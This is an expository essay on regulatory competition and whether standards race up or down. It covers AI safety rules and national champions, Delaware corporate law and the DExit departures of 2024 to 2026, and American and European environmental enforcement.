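Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, found much more uniformity. Of the 177 firms they studied, 75 per cent used the same policy for American and European users, according to NYU Law's *Catching Spills*. The two results are partly compatible, because a company can use one policy for everyone, as Pinterest did, and still give Americans fewer rights. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis also found that firms extended cheap protections to Americans more often than expensive ones, which is consistent with the developer's choice above. But the best predictor was whether a firm had a physical presence in the EU, which the cost of separate versions doesn't easily explain. Marotta-Wurgler suggests that European staff may persuade their American colleagues to take the law seriously.

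Companies may not keep the promises in their privacy policies. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, measured behaviour instead, by tracking how often more than 110,000 websites contacted outside technology providers. Sites cut these contacts substantially after the GDPR took effect, including sites that the law didn't bind. The data end six months after the law took effect, so they don't show whether the change lasted. Still, some protection spread even though websites can easily show Europeans a different page.

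### Rules on products and rules on production

A ban on lead paint in toys is a product standard, a rule on what companies sell. It applies to domestic and imported toys alike, so a toymaker can't avoid it by moving its factory abroad. A limit on smoke from toy factories is a process standard, a rule on how companies make things, and normally binds only factories inside the country. Toymakers can avoid it by moving. Those that stay compete with cheaper imports that look the same, so they have a reason to ask for a weaker limit.

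This is why many scholars, including Swire, doubted that the California effect would do much to raise process standards. Bradford disagrees, citing European restrictions on genetically modified crops. These are rules on what companies may sell, but they have changed how some American farmers work. Farmers who grow both approved and unapproved crops need separate fields, equipment and storage, so some grow only EU-approved varieties, wherever they plan to sell them.

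Trade may also spread process standards through politics and habit. Greenhill and co-authors found that labour rights in exporting countries depend less on how much they trade than on how well their trading partners protect workers. Perkins and Neumayer (2012), in *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?*, found a similar link for car emission standards, which are product standards, in developing countries that export to stricter markets. Both findings are correlations, but they fit a race to the top better than a race to the bottom.

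A government can also make a process rule a condition of sale by banning the sale of any model whose developer skipped a required step, wherever the work took place. The rule then applies to foreign developers just as a product standard would. This matters more for AI than for toys, because a developer can sell the model from one expensive training run in every market.

| AI rule | Kind of standard | Will it spread through the market? |
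|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Product | Probably, if developers have to retrain a model to pass. Less likely if a filter for local users is enough. |
| Labels telling users that they are dealing with AI | Product | Perhaps not, since developers can show a label only to local users. But extending it costs little. |
| Risk assessment during training | Process | Unlikely if it binds only local laboratories. Likely if it is a condition of sale, because the same training run serves other markets. |
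| Security of model weights | Process | Unlikely if it binds only local laboratories. Possible as a condition of sale, but hard to check abroad. |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. A customer can't tell from a chatbot's answers how well its developer protects its weights. If Norland made good security a condition of sale, a developer would have to protect every copy of the weights, since a thief needs only one. But Norland's inspectors have no right to enter a data centre in Sudland, so they would depend on the developer's documents or on Sudland's help.

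Release tests have a different weakness. A developer can launch a model elsewhere first and submit it for testing in the strict country later, without making a second version. Film distributors staggered DVD releases in the same way. Tests required for sale also don't cover a model that a developer uses only inside its own company, even if the model is dangerous.

### The 2022 forecast for the EU AI Act

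In August 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft, Siegmann and Anderljung forecast that companies would apply parts of it outside Europe and that other governments would copy parts of it. They based this on the EU's share of the world AI market, which they put at 15 per cent or more, and on the dominance of a few multinational companies. They also expected the EU's rules to be stricter than most and generally well made, and customers in the EU to keep buying AI products once the rules applied.

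Much of the argument in "The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence" depends on early forking, which means splitting a system into two versions at an early stage of development. A developer that needs different training data for Europe may have to train and maintain a second model, so it may find it cheaper to sell the European version everywhere. A late fork costs much less. Tesla, for example, met a European rule on driver assistance by cutting some Autopilot functions there with a software update, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

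Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast therefore varied by product. They thought medical devices that use AI were likely to follow EU rules worldwide, because manufacturers usually make one device for all markets and would have to repeat expensive studies for a second version. They thought credit scoring was unlikely to do so, because it is mostly a national business. They also doubted that the requirement to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot would spread much, unless customers came to see the notice as a sign of quality.

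The EU's draft AI Act didn't yet put duties on general-purpose AI models, which matter most to frontier developers. Siegmann and Anderljung thought developers would apply EU rules to some of these models worldwide if the final law covered them, if compliance required changes during training, and if the market for high-risk uses grew large. The final law did cover general-purpose models. But the draft's high-risk category included only an estimated 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market, and a developer could avoid the extra duties by forbidding high-risk uses. OpenAI already barred customers from using GPT-3 to decide who qualified for credit or a job.

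Siegmann and Anderljung expected mainly countries that trade heavily with the EU to copy its AI rules, and thought China more likely to do so than the US federal government. They thought the EU's requirements for high-risk systems could become a worldwide model of responsible development. They also expected multinational AI companies to lobby other governments for similar rules, but were unsure how often the lobbying would succeed. American and Californian rules had often spread this way, but Siegmann and Anderljung knew of only one EU example, a scheme for environmental management.

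They also had doubts about enforcement. The European Commission expected each member state to need only 1 to 25 more staff for the Act, and companies won't redesign a product worldwide to meet a rule that nobody enforces in Europe. The forecast also assumes that the EU will keep its rules stricter than those of other large markets, which is harder if it wants its own developers to catch up.

### What strict rules do for a champion

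Strict rules can help a champion by raising its foreign rivals' costs. Bradford argues that European companies that have paid to meet EU rules want their competitors to face the same ones at home and abroad. They then lobby alongside environmental and consumer groups, which want the rules for other reasons. For example, the EU explicitly gave its airlines' competitiveness as a reason for including foreign airlines in its emissions trading scheme.

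Not every strict rule helps a national champion, because one-off costs weigh most on small companies. If a champion earns 30 and a foreign rival earns 300, a rule that costs each of them 15 takes half of the champion's revenue but only a twentieth of the rival's. Peukert and colleagues found that after the GDPR, web technology providers all suffered losses, but Google lost relatively less and gained market share in advertising and analytics. A champion behind the frontier does better under a rule that applies only to models more capable than its own, since only its rivals pay to comply.

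A government can export its rules without having a champion if it has enough customers. The GDPR changed how Google and Facebook, both American companies, treated people outside Europe. A government without a champion may find it easier to be strict, since the costs fall mainly on foreign shareholders. Canada has Cohere, but with only about 40 million people it has little power to make foreign developers change their products, and buying shares in Cohere doesn't add to that power.

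Large strict markets also reduce what a champion gains when its own government loosens the rules. In the game, Norland and Sudland can both stay strict only if the business that a lax country's champion takes from its rival is worth no more than 1, and the example set it at 2. If more than half of that business is in markets that refuse untested models, the gain falls below 1, and both countries can stay strict if they trust each other enough.

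A government can't always both shelter its champion and export its rules. A rule costly enough to drive foreign developers out leaves the home market to the champion, but those developers then have no reason to follow the rule anywhere else.

### Fragmentation

Governments may keep their own rules instead of loosening them together or converging on strict ones. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold expect many to do so, at least in the short to medium term. Their article, *AI regulation* (2025), treats regulation as a game in which governments compete with one another while companies decide whether to comply, evade the rules or leave. A government that tolerates differences between countries lets companies exploit the laxest rules. If it insists on its own rules everywhere, companies have to build separate products, so they lose economies of scale and people lose access to some products.

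Lancieri and colleagues accept that the Brussels effect can happen, as when Apple switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them. But they think it unlikely for AI, because governments connect AI with national security, economic independence and industrial policy, and will accept higher costs to keep control. They note that Meta and Apple delayed or withheld their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. They expect governments to insist on their own rules on matters such as computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate, mostly with allies, where common rules bring clear economic benefits. Their prediction rests on a stylised model and past cases, and delayed launches may end once companies know what a law requires.

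National champions make fragmentation more likely. If a foreign developer leaves a country without a champion, its customers there may have no good substitute. In a country with one, they can switch to the champion, which collects some of the 30 that the foreign developer gave up. The government then has less reason to relax its rules to bring the foreign developer back, and those rules no longer affect what that developer sells elsewhere.

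## What has competition over company law done to shareholder protection?

American company law is the oldest test of the idea of a race to the bottom, because an American company can change the law that governs it without moving any employees. It can register in any of the fifty states, wherever its headquarters are, and that state's law determines what its managers owe its shareholders. Lawyers call this rule the internal affairs doctrine. The choice covers little else, so a company registered in Delaware with a factory in Ohio still has to follow Ohio's pollution rules.

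A company can also switch states later, usually by merging into an empty subsidiary registered in the new state. The board has to propose the move, and holders of a majority of the voting shares have to approve it. *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (Romano, 2014) treats the arrangement as a market in which states sell company law and companies pay for it, mainly through an annual franchise tax.

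Delaware has less than a third of one per cent of the American population but is the legal home of about two-thirds of the Fortune 500, a list of the country's largest companies. Registering companies supports more than a third of the state's operating budget, according to *Examining the corporate franchise's impact on Delaware's economy* (Bouthier, 2026). That is more than $2.3 billion of the $6.99 billion budget the state Senate approved for the year from July 2026 (Harmon, 2026, *Delaware Senate approves a $6.99B operating budget for FY27*). Delaware therefore has a strong reason to write laws that companies like.

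### Cary, Winter and the power to choose

In 1974 William Cary, a law professor who had headed the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued that competition between states over company law harms shareholders. Managers decide where a company registers, so a state that wants the registration fees has to please managers. Cary examined recent decisions by Delaware's Supreme Court, found them too favorable to managers, and called the result a "race for the bottom".

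Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that if a state lets managers exploit shareholders, investors pay less for shares in companies registered there, and those companies find it more expensive to raise money. They then fail, or a buyer takes them over and replaces the managers. He concluded that managers who want to keep their jobs will choose a state whose law protects shareholders.

Both accounts assume that companies can move easily and that states compete for them, but they differ over whose wishes decide the move. Kahan (2023), in *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited*, argues that the answer depends on who inside the company has the power to choose and how much of the loss from a bad choice that person bears, and has almost nothing to do with the states.

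Suppose a lax law is worth 3 to a company's founder, who would face fewer lawsuits, but reduces the company's value by 10. Before the company sells shares to the public, the founder owns all of it and would lose 10 to gain 3, so the founder chooses the strict law. The founder then sells 80 per cent of the company but keeps special shares with enough votes to win any ballot. The founder now bears only 2 of the 10 loss, and so gains by moving the company to the lax state. Without the special shares, the other shareholders could block the move. Investors who foresee the move will pay less for the shares, so Winter's mechanism still works to some extent, but it relies on investors correctly guessing what the founder will do.

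### What share prices show

An event study compares a company's share price around an announcement with the price predicted from the wider market's movements. By 2002, researchers had run eight such studies of companies that changed their state of incorporation, mostly to Delaware. On average, share prices rose 1.28 per cent more than predicted. Romano and other supporters of state competition took this as strong evidence that such competition benefits shareholders.

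Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2002), in *Does the Evidence Favor State Competition in Corporate Law?*, thought the evidence much weaker. They considered the two earliest studies unreliable, partly because one of them measured prices over two years. The other six show an average gain of 1.16 per cent, but most of that comes from Romano's own 1985 study, which found a gain of 4.18 per cent across 150 moves. Without it, the average is about 0.3 per cent. The largest study, Heron and Lewellen (1998), found a fall of 0.15 per cent across 294 moves, which was not statistically significant.

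Even if share prices reliably rise when companies move, the new state's law might not be the cause, because companies don't move at random times. Of Romano's 150 companies, 63 were pursuing mergers and acquisitions, which tend to raise share prices anyway. Managers can also schedule the vote for a time when business is going well. If a company moves to protect itself from a takeover, investors may conclude that a bid is likely and pay more for the shares, even if they dislike the new law. Heron and Lewellen left out moves that coincided with other important news, such as a higher dividend, which may be why they found no overall gain. In their study, prices fell when companies moved to block takeovers and rose when companies moved to limit directors' liability.

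Other researchers compared companies registered in Delaware with companies registered elsewhere. Robert Daines found that between 1981 and 1996 the Delaware companies had a higher Tobin's Q, which is a company's market value divided by its book value. But the gap fell from 12 per cent in 1986 to a statistically insignificant 5 per cent in 1987, and Bebchuk and colleagues could not identify a legal change big enough to explain the drop. Guhan Subramanian found a gap of 2 to 3 per cent from 1991 to 1996 and none afterwards. Bebchuk and colleagues suspect that the companies differed in ways unrelated to the law. If registering in Delaware added 5 per cent to a company's value, managers who registered elsewhere were passing up an easy gain, so their companies must have differed in some other way, which could also explain the gap in value.

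Robert Anderson and Jeffrey Manns found a better comparison in mergers. A merger can bring a company's assets under Delaware law, if the buyer is registered there and the target elsewhere, or remove them from it, if the reverse is true. If Delaware law added or destroyed much value, shareholders' returns should differ between the two kinds of deal. Anderson and Manns found no statistically detectable difference, and concluded that companies' choices of state resemble neither a race to the top nor a race to the bottom.

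Comparing states can't show what competition has done to all of them. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that Delaware is probably slightly better for shareholders than other states, because its courts are experienced and lawyers everywhere know its law. But they argue that competition may have pushed every state, including Delaware, towards laws that favour managers.

Brian Cheffins, Steven Bank and Harwell Wells came closer to measuring this by scoring shareholders' rights since 1899 under Delaware law, Illinois law and the Model Business Corporation Act, a template that many states copy. On two of their three scoring systems, rights declined modestly under all three bodies of law. Kahan points out that for much of that time neither Illinois nor the template's drafters were competing hard for companies. Competition therefore probably wasn't the main cause of the decline, unless Illinois and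 the drafters were following Delaware's lead.

### Laws against takeovers

Managers' interests conflict most sharply with shareholders' when a bidder tries to buy the company against the managers' wishes. The bidder offers shareholders more than the market price and often replaces the managers. Since the late 1960s, states have passed laws that make such bids harder, and more than forty now have at least one. If these laws reduce the value of companies, and competition rewards states for protecting shareholders, companies should avoid the states with the toughest laws.

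Subramanian, and separately Bebchuk and Cohen, found instead that companies were more likely to stay registered in their home state, rather than in Delaware, if the home state had anti-takeover laws. California had none and kept relatively few of its companies. Massachusetts, Ohio and Pennsylvania passed extreme versions, and the share prices of companies registered there fell, but these states did no worse at keeping or attracting companies.

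Ofer Eldar and Lorenzo Magnolfi identified 607 cases between 1995 and 2013 in which companies changed the state where they were registered. They found that public companies were less likely to register in states with strong anti-takeover laws. Kahan doubts that most of these laws matter, because a board can already stop a bidder with a "poison pill", which lets every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares at a discount. In his own study of companies going public, anti-takeover laws had no significant effect on the choice of state once he controlled for the quality of a state's courts and the flexibility of its law. The studies therefore don't settle whether anti-takeover laws attract companies to a state.

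The origin of these laws is more relevant to national champions. Committees of business lawyers usually propose changes to company law, but Romano found that outside Delaware, takeover laws typically began with a request from the managers of one local company facing a bid, or from a chamber of commerce acting for it. Legislators who agreed were protecting a particular company and had little reason to consider what other states were doing. Delaware competes hardest for registrations, yet more than twenty states passed the second generation of takeover laws before it did, and Romano considers its version milder than most. Bebchuk and colleagues dispute that Delaware's approach is moderate overall. If Romano is right, favouritism towards individual local companies weakened shareholder protection more than competition between states did.

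### Most states do not compete

Kahan and Ehud Kamar argued in 2001 and 2002 that Delaware was the only state making a serious effort to attract companies. Most other states charged a small flat fee, or taxed companies on their business in the state regardless of where they were registered, so more registrations would have brought in almost no money. No other state had built an equivalent of Delaware's Court of Chancery, where specialist judges decide company disputes without a jury.

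The numbers support them. *Vigorous Race or Leisurely Walk* (Bebchuk and Hamdani, 2002) reports that Delaware had about 85 per cent of the public companies that registered outside their home state, or about 3,744 companies, while no other state had attracted as many as 180. Bebchuk and Hamdani think challenging Delaware would be futile, because it could copy any improvement before many companies had moved. Kahan and Kamar put more weight on politics. In most states, creating a specialist court would require a constitutional amendment, and lawyers who represent plaintiffs would resist losing jury trials.

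Romano replies that many states compete defensively, to stop local companies from leaving for Delaware. In 1985 Delaware's Supreme Court held directors liable for approving a merger without properly informing themselves of the company's value. Delaware's legislature then allowed companies to limit or remove directors' liability for carelessness, and by 1987 thirty-five states had reduced directors' exposure to lawsuits. Several of them officially recorded the danger of losing companies to Delaware as a reason. These states loosened a rule because another state had, as a race to the bottom requires, but it is less clear that shareholders lost. Insurance for directors had become scarce and expensive, and without it companies might have struggled to recruit good directors.

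North Dakota tried to attract companies with a law that favoured shareholders, but by 2013 it had only two public companies (O'Quinn 2025, *Texas and “DExits”*). Boards had no reason to propose a move that would weaken them. However, shareholders didn't support activist investors' twelve proposals to move either, so managers' self-interest can't be the whole explanation.

Nevada did better with the opposite approach. In 2003 it raised its maximum franchise tax from $85 to $11,100, and it passed laws that protect managers from shareholders' lawsuits. Michal Barzuza concluded that Nevada was selling lax law to a niche. About 6 to 7 per cent of companies registered outside their home state were in Nevada, and these companies had to correct their published accounts more often than others did. Larry Ribstein suggested, more charitably, that small companies with little to gain from shareholder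 lawsuits chose Nevada to avoid the cost of those lawsuits. For two decades Nevada's lax law didn't lead Delaware to loosen its own, although Barzuza warned that a real race to the bottom would follow if other states copied Nevada.

### Delaware under pressure, 2024 to 2026

In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled a $56 billion pay package that Tesla had granted to its chief executive, Elon Musk. The judge ruled that Musk had controlled the negotiation despite holding only 21.9 per cent of the company. Delaware's Supreme Court later reversed the cancellation, but by then Musk had told followers to "never incorporate your company in the state of Delaware" and Tesla had moved to Texas. Other companies moved to Nevada, and Meta and Walmart were reportedly considering leaving. *Is “DExit” real?*, by Hoggatt, Litowitz and colleagues, describes how Delaware, Texas and Nevada changed their laws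 in the spring of 2025.

| Law | Passed | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware's SB 21 | March 2025 | A shareholder generally needs at least a third of the votes to count as controlling a company. Deals with controlling shareholders are easier to defend in court, and shareholders can demand fewer internal records. |
| Nevada's AB 239 | May 2025 | Directors and officers are liable only for fraud, intentional misconduct or knowingly breaking the law. Controlling shareholders owe very limited duties to the others. |
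| Texas's SB 29 | May 2025 | Courts have to presume that directors acted properly. Companies can require shareholders to own up to 3 per cent of the shares before suing directors on the company's behalf. |

Under SB 21, Musk's 21.9 per cent stake would have been too small to make him a controlling shareholder. The Texas threshold could be a bigger obstacle. Dell was worth about $258 billion when it moved to Texas in June 2026. If it set the threshold at 3 per cent, shareholders would need to own about $7.7 billion of its shares to bring such a lawsuit.

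Some shareholders challenged SB 21, arguing that the legislature had taken away powers that belonged to the Court of Chancery. Delaware's Supreme Court rejected the argument on 27 February 2026 (Foley & Lardner, *DExit One Year Later*, 2026).

Delaware's new law looks like a result of regulatory competition. The state depends on fees from companies incorporated there, and companies were leaving when legislators passed SB 21, which O'Quinn says strongly favours managers. Nevada and Texas passed their own laws two months later, but both were already trying to attract companies and might have passed them without SB 21. It is harder to say whether shareholders are worse off, since the old rules also let some of them bring costly lawsuits with little merit.

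SB 21 did not stop companies from leaving Delaware. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* counts 33 public companies worth at least $250 million that left between January 2024 and 1 July 2026, and five that moved in. Twelve of the 33 left in the first half of 2026, seven for Texas and five for Nevada. *Delaware's federal court forced litigation funders into the open* (Sonnenfeld and Tian, 2026) reports that Virtu Financial, a trading firm that was fighting a shareholder lawsuit in the Court of Chancery, announced on 4 November that it too would move to Texas. Some companies leave partly to save money. *The race for corporate America* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Sonoma Pharmaceuticals pays Delaware about $200,000 a year and expected to pay Nevada $650.

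Most companies have stayed in Delaware, and new ones still choose it. Among companies worth over $250 million that went public, Delaware's share fell to 77 per cent in 2025 and recovered to 87 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Analysis Group. Foley & Lardner put the 2025 share at about 62 per cent of all companies going public, down from between 80 and 93 per cent for most of the previous decade. The largest company to go public in 2026, Musk's SpaceX, registered in Texas at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, so large that Delaware's share by value was only 7 per cent. Investors' willingness to pay that much suggests a state's law may matter little to them when they badly want the shares.

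A founder or large shareholder controlled most of the companies that left Delaware. Of the 16 large companies that left between January 2024 and June 2025, ten had an owner with at least a third of the votes, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *DExit*. In the first half of 2026, six of the twelve that left did. At Dream Finders Homes, a builder, one shareholder held 84 per cent of the votes, enough to decide the move alone.

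In companies without a controlling shareholder, shareholders were more selective. FirstCash, a chain of pawnshops, won only 54 per cent support for its move to Texas, and shareholders of the aircraft maker Archer Aviation rejected its proposed move, with 31 per cent in favour. Chekroun, Bansal and Bansal (2026), in *The Delaware Paradigm, Part Three*, expect Delaware to keep companies that have many small shareholders, and Nevada and Texas to attract those with a dominant one.

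### What carries over to AI

Competition over company law tends to favour whoever chooses the law. Founders about to sell shares have reason to choose a law that investors trust, but once they have sold most of their shares and kept the votes, they have reason to choose one that protects them instead. Predicting where competition over AI safety rules will lead therefore requires knowing who can choose the rules and who would be harmed by accidents.

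AI developers have less choice over safety rules than American companies have over company law. A company can move its registration to another state with a shareholder vote and some legal fees. A developer that registered in Nevada would still be bound by the rules that apply to its laboratories and sales elsewhere, and escaping those rules would cost far more. Departures from Delaware have been modest even though moving is cheap, which is some reason to expect fewer AI developers to move in search of lax rules.

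A national champion may not need to move abroad, because it can ask its own government to change the rules. The closest parallel in company law is the local company that persuaded its state to pass a takeover law. The law protected the company's managers from takeovers, but shareholders, many of them in other states, lost the chance to sell their shares at a higher price.

Winter's reply to Cary also applies poorly to AI, since it assumes that people hurt by a bad law can respond by paying less. Investors can pay less for shares, and an AI developer's customers can pay less for an unreliable model. But someone harmed by a stranger's cyberattack using a leaked model never bought anything from the developer, so they cannot respond this way. Romano's defence of state competition depends on this difference. She argues that company law does no significant harm to outsiders, and like Revesz she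 makes an exception for harm that crosses borders. If courts made developers pay for harm to outsiders, shareholders would have to consider it when valuing a developer, and Winter's argument would apply somewhat better.

American states also compete under a national government that can overrule them. Congress has already taken over parts of company law, including the rules on insider trading. Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, argues that Delaware must adopt rules that federal lawmakers can accept or lose control of that area of law to them. Kahan and Edward Rock think the threat is serious only after a major scandal, when voters demand action. Either way, the mild effects researchers have found in company law arose under a limit that governments competing over AI do not face.

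## Have environmental rules been competed downwards?

Environmental law is a closer parallel to AI safety than company law is, because factory smoke harms people who never bought the factory's products or shares. American states are a good place to look for a race to the bottom because they compete for factories and mines under the same federal pollution laws. Those laws set minimum standards and leave most of the inspecting and fining to state agencies. A state that wants to please a mining company can't easily set its written rules below the federal minimum, but it can inspect less often. Several of the main studies therefore measure enforcement instead of written rules.

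### How to tell a race from imitation

Race-to-the-bottom theory predicts that a state will reduce enforcement if its rivals enforce less than it does, but will not increase enforcement if they enforce more. Suppose a state inspects 50 of every 100 mines each year. If its rivals inspect only 40, it would cut its inspections towards 40, because mining companies might otherwise prefer those states. If its rivals inspect 60, it would stay at 50, because it is already the more attractive place to mine.

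| How a state behaves | When rivals are laxer | When rivals are stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | Loosens | Stays the same |
| Race to the top | Stays the same | Tightens |
| Imitation in both directions | Loosens | Tightens |
| No reaction | Stays the same | Stays the same |

Researchers look for a lopsided response because states can change their enforcement together without competing. Two neighbours may both cut inspections in a year when coal prices fall or federal grants shrink. A shared cause would normally affect strict and lax states alike, so it can't easily explain why only the strict ones react. Chance doesn't explain it either, because a state that happened to inspect a lot one year will probably inspect less the next, while one that happened to inspect little will probably inspect more.

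### What American states did

Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, applied this test to state enforcement of federal laws on air pollution, water pollution and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000, comparing each state's enforcement with that of the states it competes with for investment. States clearly reacted to one another, but not in the one-sided way that race-to-the-bottom theory predicts. They loosened enforcement when their rivals did, but they also tightened it when their rivals did, even when this made them less attractive to investors.

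Konisky also surveyed senior staff in state environmental agencies across the country for the doctoral thesis *Regulatory competition and the politics of environmental enforcement*. Their answers supported the finding that agencies respond to what competing states do. Some states had weakened their efforts because of economic competition and others had strengthened them.

*Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (Konisky 2007) describes conflicting results from other researchers' earlier studies. Fredriksson and Millimet measured strictness by what manufacturers in each state had to spend on pollution control. They found that states responded to changes in states that had started out stricter but ignored changes in those that had started out laxer, which is closer to a race to the top. In 2006, Woods found the opposite for the enforcement of mining rules. States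 adjusted their enforcement when it was stricter than their competitors', but not when it was laxer.

Konisky suspected that the most vulnerable states were racing to the bottom even if states on average were not. He expected the most pressure to loosen regulation in states with small, slow-growing or heavily polluting economies, or with companies that could easily leave. Only the size of the economy helped predict how states reacted, and the evidence for that was modest. In several cases, the only states that reacted to their competitors were those expected to feel the least pressure.

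In *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited* (2026), Konisky and Woods together repeated the test on a longer record, using 35 years of evidence on surface mining and air pollution. This time the response was lopsided in the way the theory predicts. For surface mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents.

The 2026 study uses 35 years of data, compared with 16 in Konisky's 2007 article, and the longer record makes a faint pattern easier to detect. The new study also leaves out water pollution and hazardous waste and adds surface mining. Woods had already found a lopsided response in mining, so that result confirms earlier work. The air pollution result is a reversal, because Konisky examined air enforcement in 2007 and found no lopsided response. The longer record may have exposed a pattern that was there all along, or states may have behaved differently in the added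 years.

One plausible explanation for the link with Republican presidents is that federal officials supervise the states' enforcement, so a state has more room to go easy on its mines when Washington is less demanding. An earlier result casts some doubt on this. Levinson, who also used pollution control costs, tested whether states competed harder after President Reagan gave them more control over environmental policy in the 1980s, and found no convincing sign that they did.

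The 2026 study deserves more weight than the 2007 article because it covers more than twice as many years and one of its authors had previously reached the opposite conclusion. It shows that states loosen in response to one another, which is one requirement of a race to the bottom, but not that they ended up worse off. Enforcement figures are also ambiguous, because a state may issue fewer fines when its officials become lenient or when its factories become cleaner.

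States have also competed through their written laws. Many have adopted "No More Stringent" laws, which forbid their environmental agencies to regulate pollution more strictly than the federal minimum. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, found that states responded to the policies of their immediate neighbours and to the costs companies faced in a wider group of economically similar states when choosing when to adopt these laws and how broad to make them. A state with such a law gives up the power to compensate if the federal government later weakens its own limits.

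### Twenty-four countries, 1970 to 2005

National governments have mostly tightened their written environmental rules. Holzinger and Sommerer, in *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?*, followed 17 environmental limits and targets in 24 countries, most of them European, from 1970 to 2005. They chose numerical rules, such as the limit on lead in petrol, so that they could tell whether each change made the rule stricter or laxer. Governments changed these rules 918 times, and 865 of the changes made them stricter.

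The sample includes process standards, which apply only to a country's own factories and which many scholars expected governments to loosen. It also includes three rules on matters that hardly affect trade, such as motorway noise.

| Kind of rule | Changes | Upward | Downward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product standards, such as exhaust limits for cars | 569 | 550 (97%) | 19 |
| Process standards, such as limits on metals in factory waste water | 253 | 229 (91%) | 24 |
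| Rules with little effect on trade, such as recycling targets | 96 | 86 (90%) | 10 |

Process standards did about as well as the rules that don't affect trade. If competition had been dragging process standards down, they should have done worse.

Few of the 53 downward changes look like responses to competition. Sixteen concern nitrogen oxides from cars. Governments raised these limits when they adopted a new European test that gives higher readings for the same car, so the rules were no looser. Many of the others concern factory waste water in Mexico and Eastern Europe. Germany relaxed some ambitious recycling targets.

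The count records the direction of each change but not its size, so one large loosening could cancel several small tightenings. A country's first limit counts as an upward change, however lax it is. Competition can also do harm without any downward change, if governments tighten less than they otherwise would have. Still, a general race to the bottom in written rules would have produced far more than 53 loosenings in 35 years.

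Holzinger and Sommerer then examined which factors were associated with the upward changes. Countries that traded more or received more foreign investment didn't tighten their rules noticeably more or less often than others. Belonging to the European Union and joining international environmental agreements both made a clear difference. The EU had set common limits for all six of the product standards and for three of the eight process standards.

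Holzinger and Sommerer suggest that governments wanted common rules partly to escape competition, and call this a "race to Brussels". A common limit works like a cartel whose members can't cheat, because the EU can enforce it. Companies in strict countries no longer have to compete with companies in lax ones, and ministers can blame Brussels if voters or industry dislike the result. The timing fits this account. The number of countries in the sample with a limit on sulphur in heating and diesel oil rose from three in 1970 to eight in 1974, and the EU adopted a common limit in 1975. But the timing also fits simpler explanations, such as a wish to control pollution that crosses borders, and Holzinger and Sommerer accept that their data can't show which motive mattered most.

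European governments therefore raised their standards while a common authority was taking away much of their freedom to lower them. Their record is weaker evidence about governments that no such authority binds, such as those of the United States and China.

### Strict on paper, lax in practice

The American and European findings can both be right, because the American research measured enforcement and the European research measured the text of the rules. Suppose a factory saves 40 a year by ignoring a pollution limit and is fined 100 if inspectors catch it. If they visit in half of all years, the expected fine is 50 a year, so the factory obeys. The government then halves the limit, which raises the saving to 60, but sends inspectors only one year in five. The expected fine falls to 20, and the factory stops obeying. Holzinger and Sommerer's method would record an improvement because the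 limit is stricter, even though the factory now pollutes as much as if there were no limit.

A government that passes a strict law but enforces it weakly can satisfy both the voters who want the law and the company that doesn't want to follow it. If the government owns the factory, it has a further reason to hold the inspectors back. EU countries, like American states, must meet common minimum limits but carry out most inspections themselves, so they could still be competing to weaken enforcement even as their standards rise.

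A loosening can also look worse on paper than it is in practice. Most Eastern European countries once had extremely strict legal limits for some kinds of pollution, which they adopted for their reputations and didn't apply. In the 1990s they replaced them with "realistic" limits. These replacements account for many of the 53 downward changes, but people living near factories may have been better protected afterwards.

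### Who followed California's car rules

California's limits on car exhaust are the original case of the California effect. Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set out their legal history in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). California began statewide work on vehicle pollution in 1957. Congress first legislated on vehicle emissions in 1965, and two years later it barred the states from setting their own limits, because carmakers feared fifty different sets of rules. It made an exception for California, which had a ten-year head start.

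California has to ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal regulator, for a waiver each time it wants stricter limits. The agency can refuse only on narrow grounds, for example if the state doesn't need the limits to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions". It has granted more than 100 waivers and refused only one request in full.

In 1977 Congress let other states adopt California's limits if they copied them exactly and gave carmakers two years' notice. Carmakers therefore never have to build for more than two sets of rules. New York's version applied from the 1993 model year and Massachusetts's from 1995, according to the California Air Resources Board's *States that have Adopted California's Vehicle Standards under Section 177* (2022). Vermont followed in 2000, Maine and Pennsylvania in 2001, and Connecticut in 2008. California alone accounted for about 11 per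 cent of US sales of new cars and light trucks. By May 2025, 17 other states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of its limits, and the states following them accounted for almost 40 per cent of new registrations.

The federal government also borrowed its first emission standards largely from California. Two years after California required cars to carry devices that detect faults in their emission controls, Congress did the same. Saikawa, in *Policy Diffusion of Automobile Emission Standards*, found a race to the top in car emission rules among countries, including developing ones.

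Strict limits spread partly because most of the states that adopted them had little to lose. Vermont gets cleaner air from the limits and has no car industry to protect. Michigan, the home of Ford and General Motors, has kept to the federal limits. If the same holds for AI, countries without a developer of their own will copy strict rules more readily than countries with a champion.

States that follow California can also drop out. Because their limits must be identical to California's, they have to adopt each new version or fall back on the federal rules. Connecticut proposed the latest versions in July 2023 but never finalised them, so it was due to return to federal rules for new cars from the 2026 model year, according to ACEEE's *State and Local Policy Database*.

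### What Washington has done to California's right

In 2019, the first Trump administration withdrew the part of a waiver that let California limit greenhouse gases from cars and require sales of electric ones. Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen then agreed with California to keep cutting emissions. They had already paid to redesign their cars and expected demand for electric cars to grow. The EPA restored the waiver in 2022.

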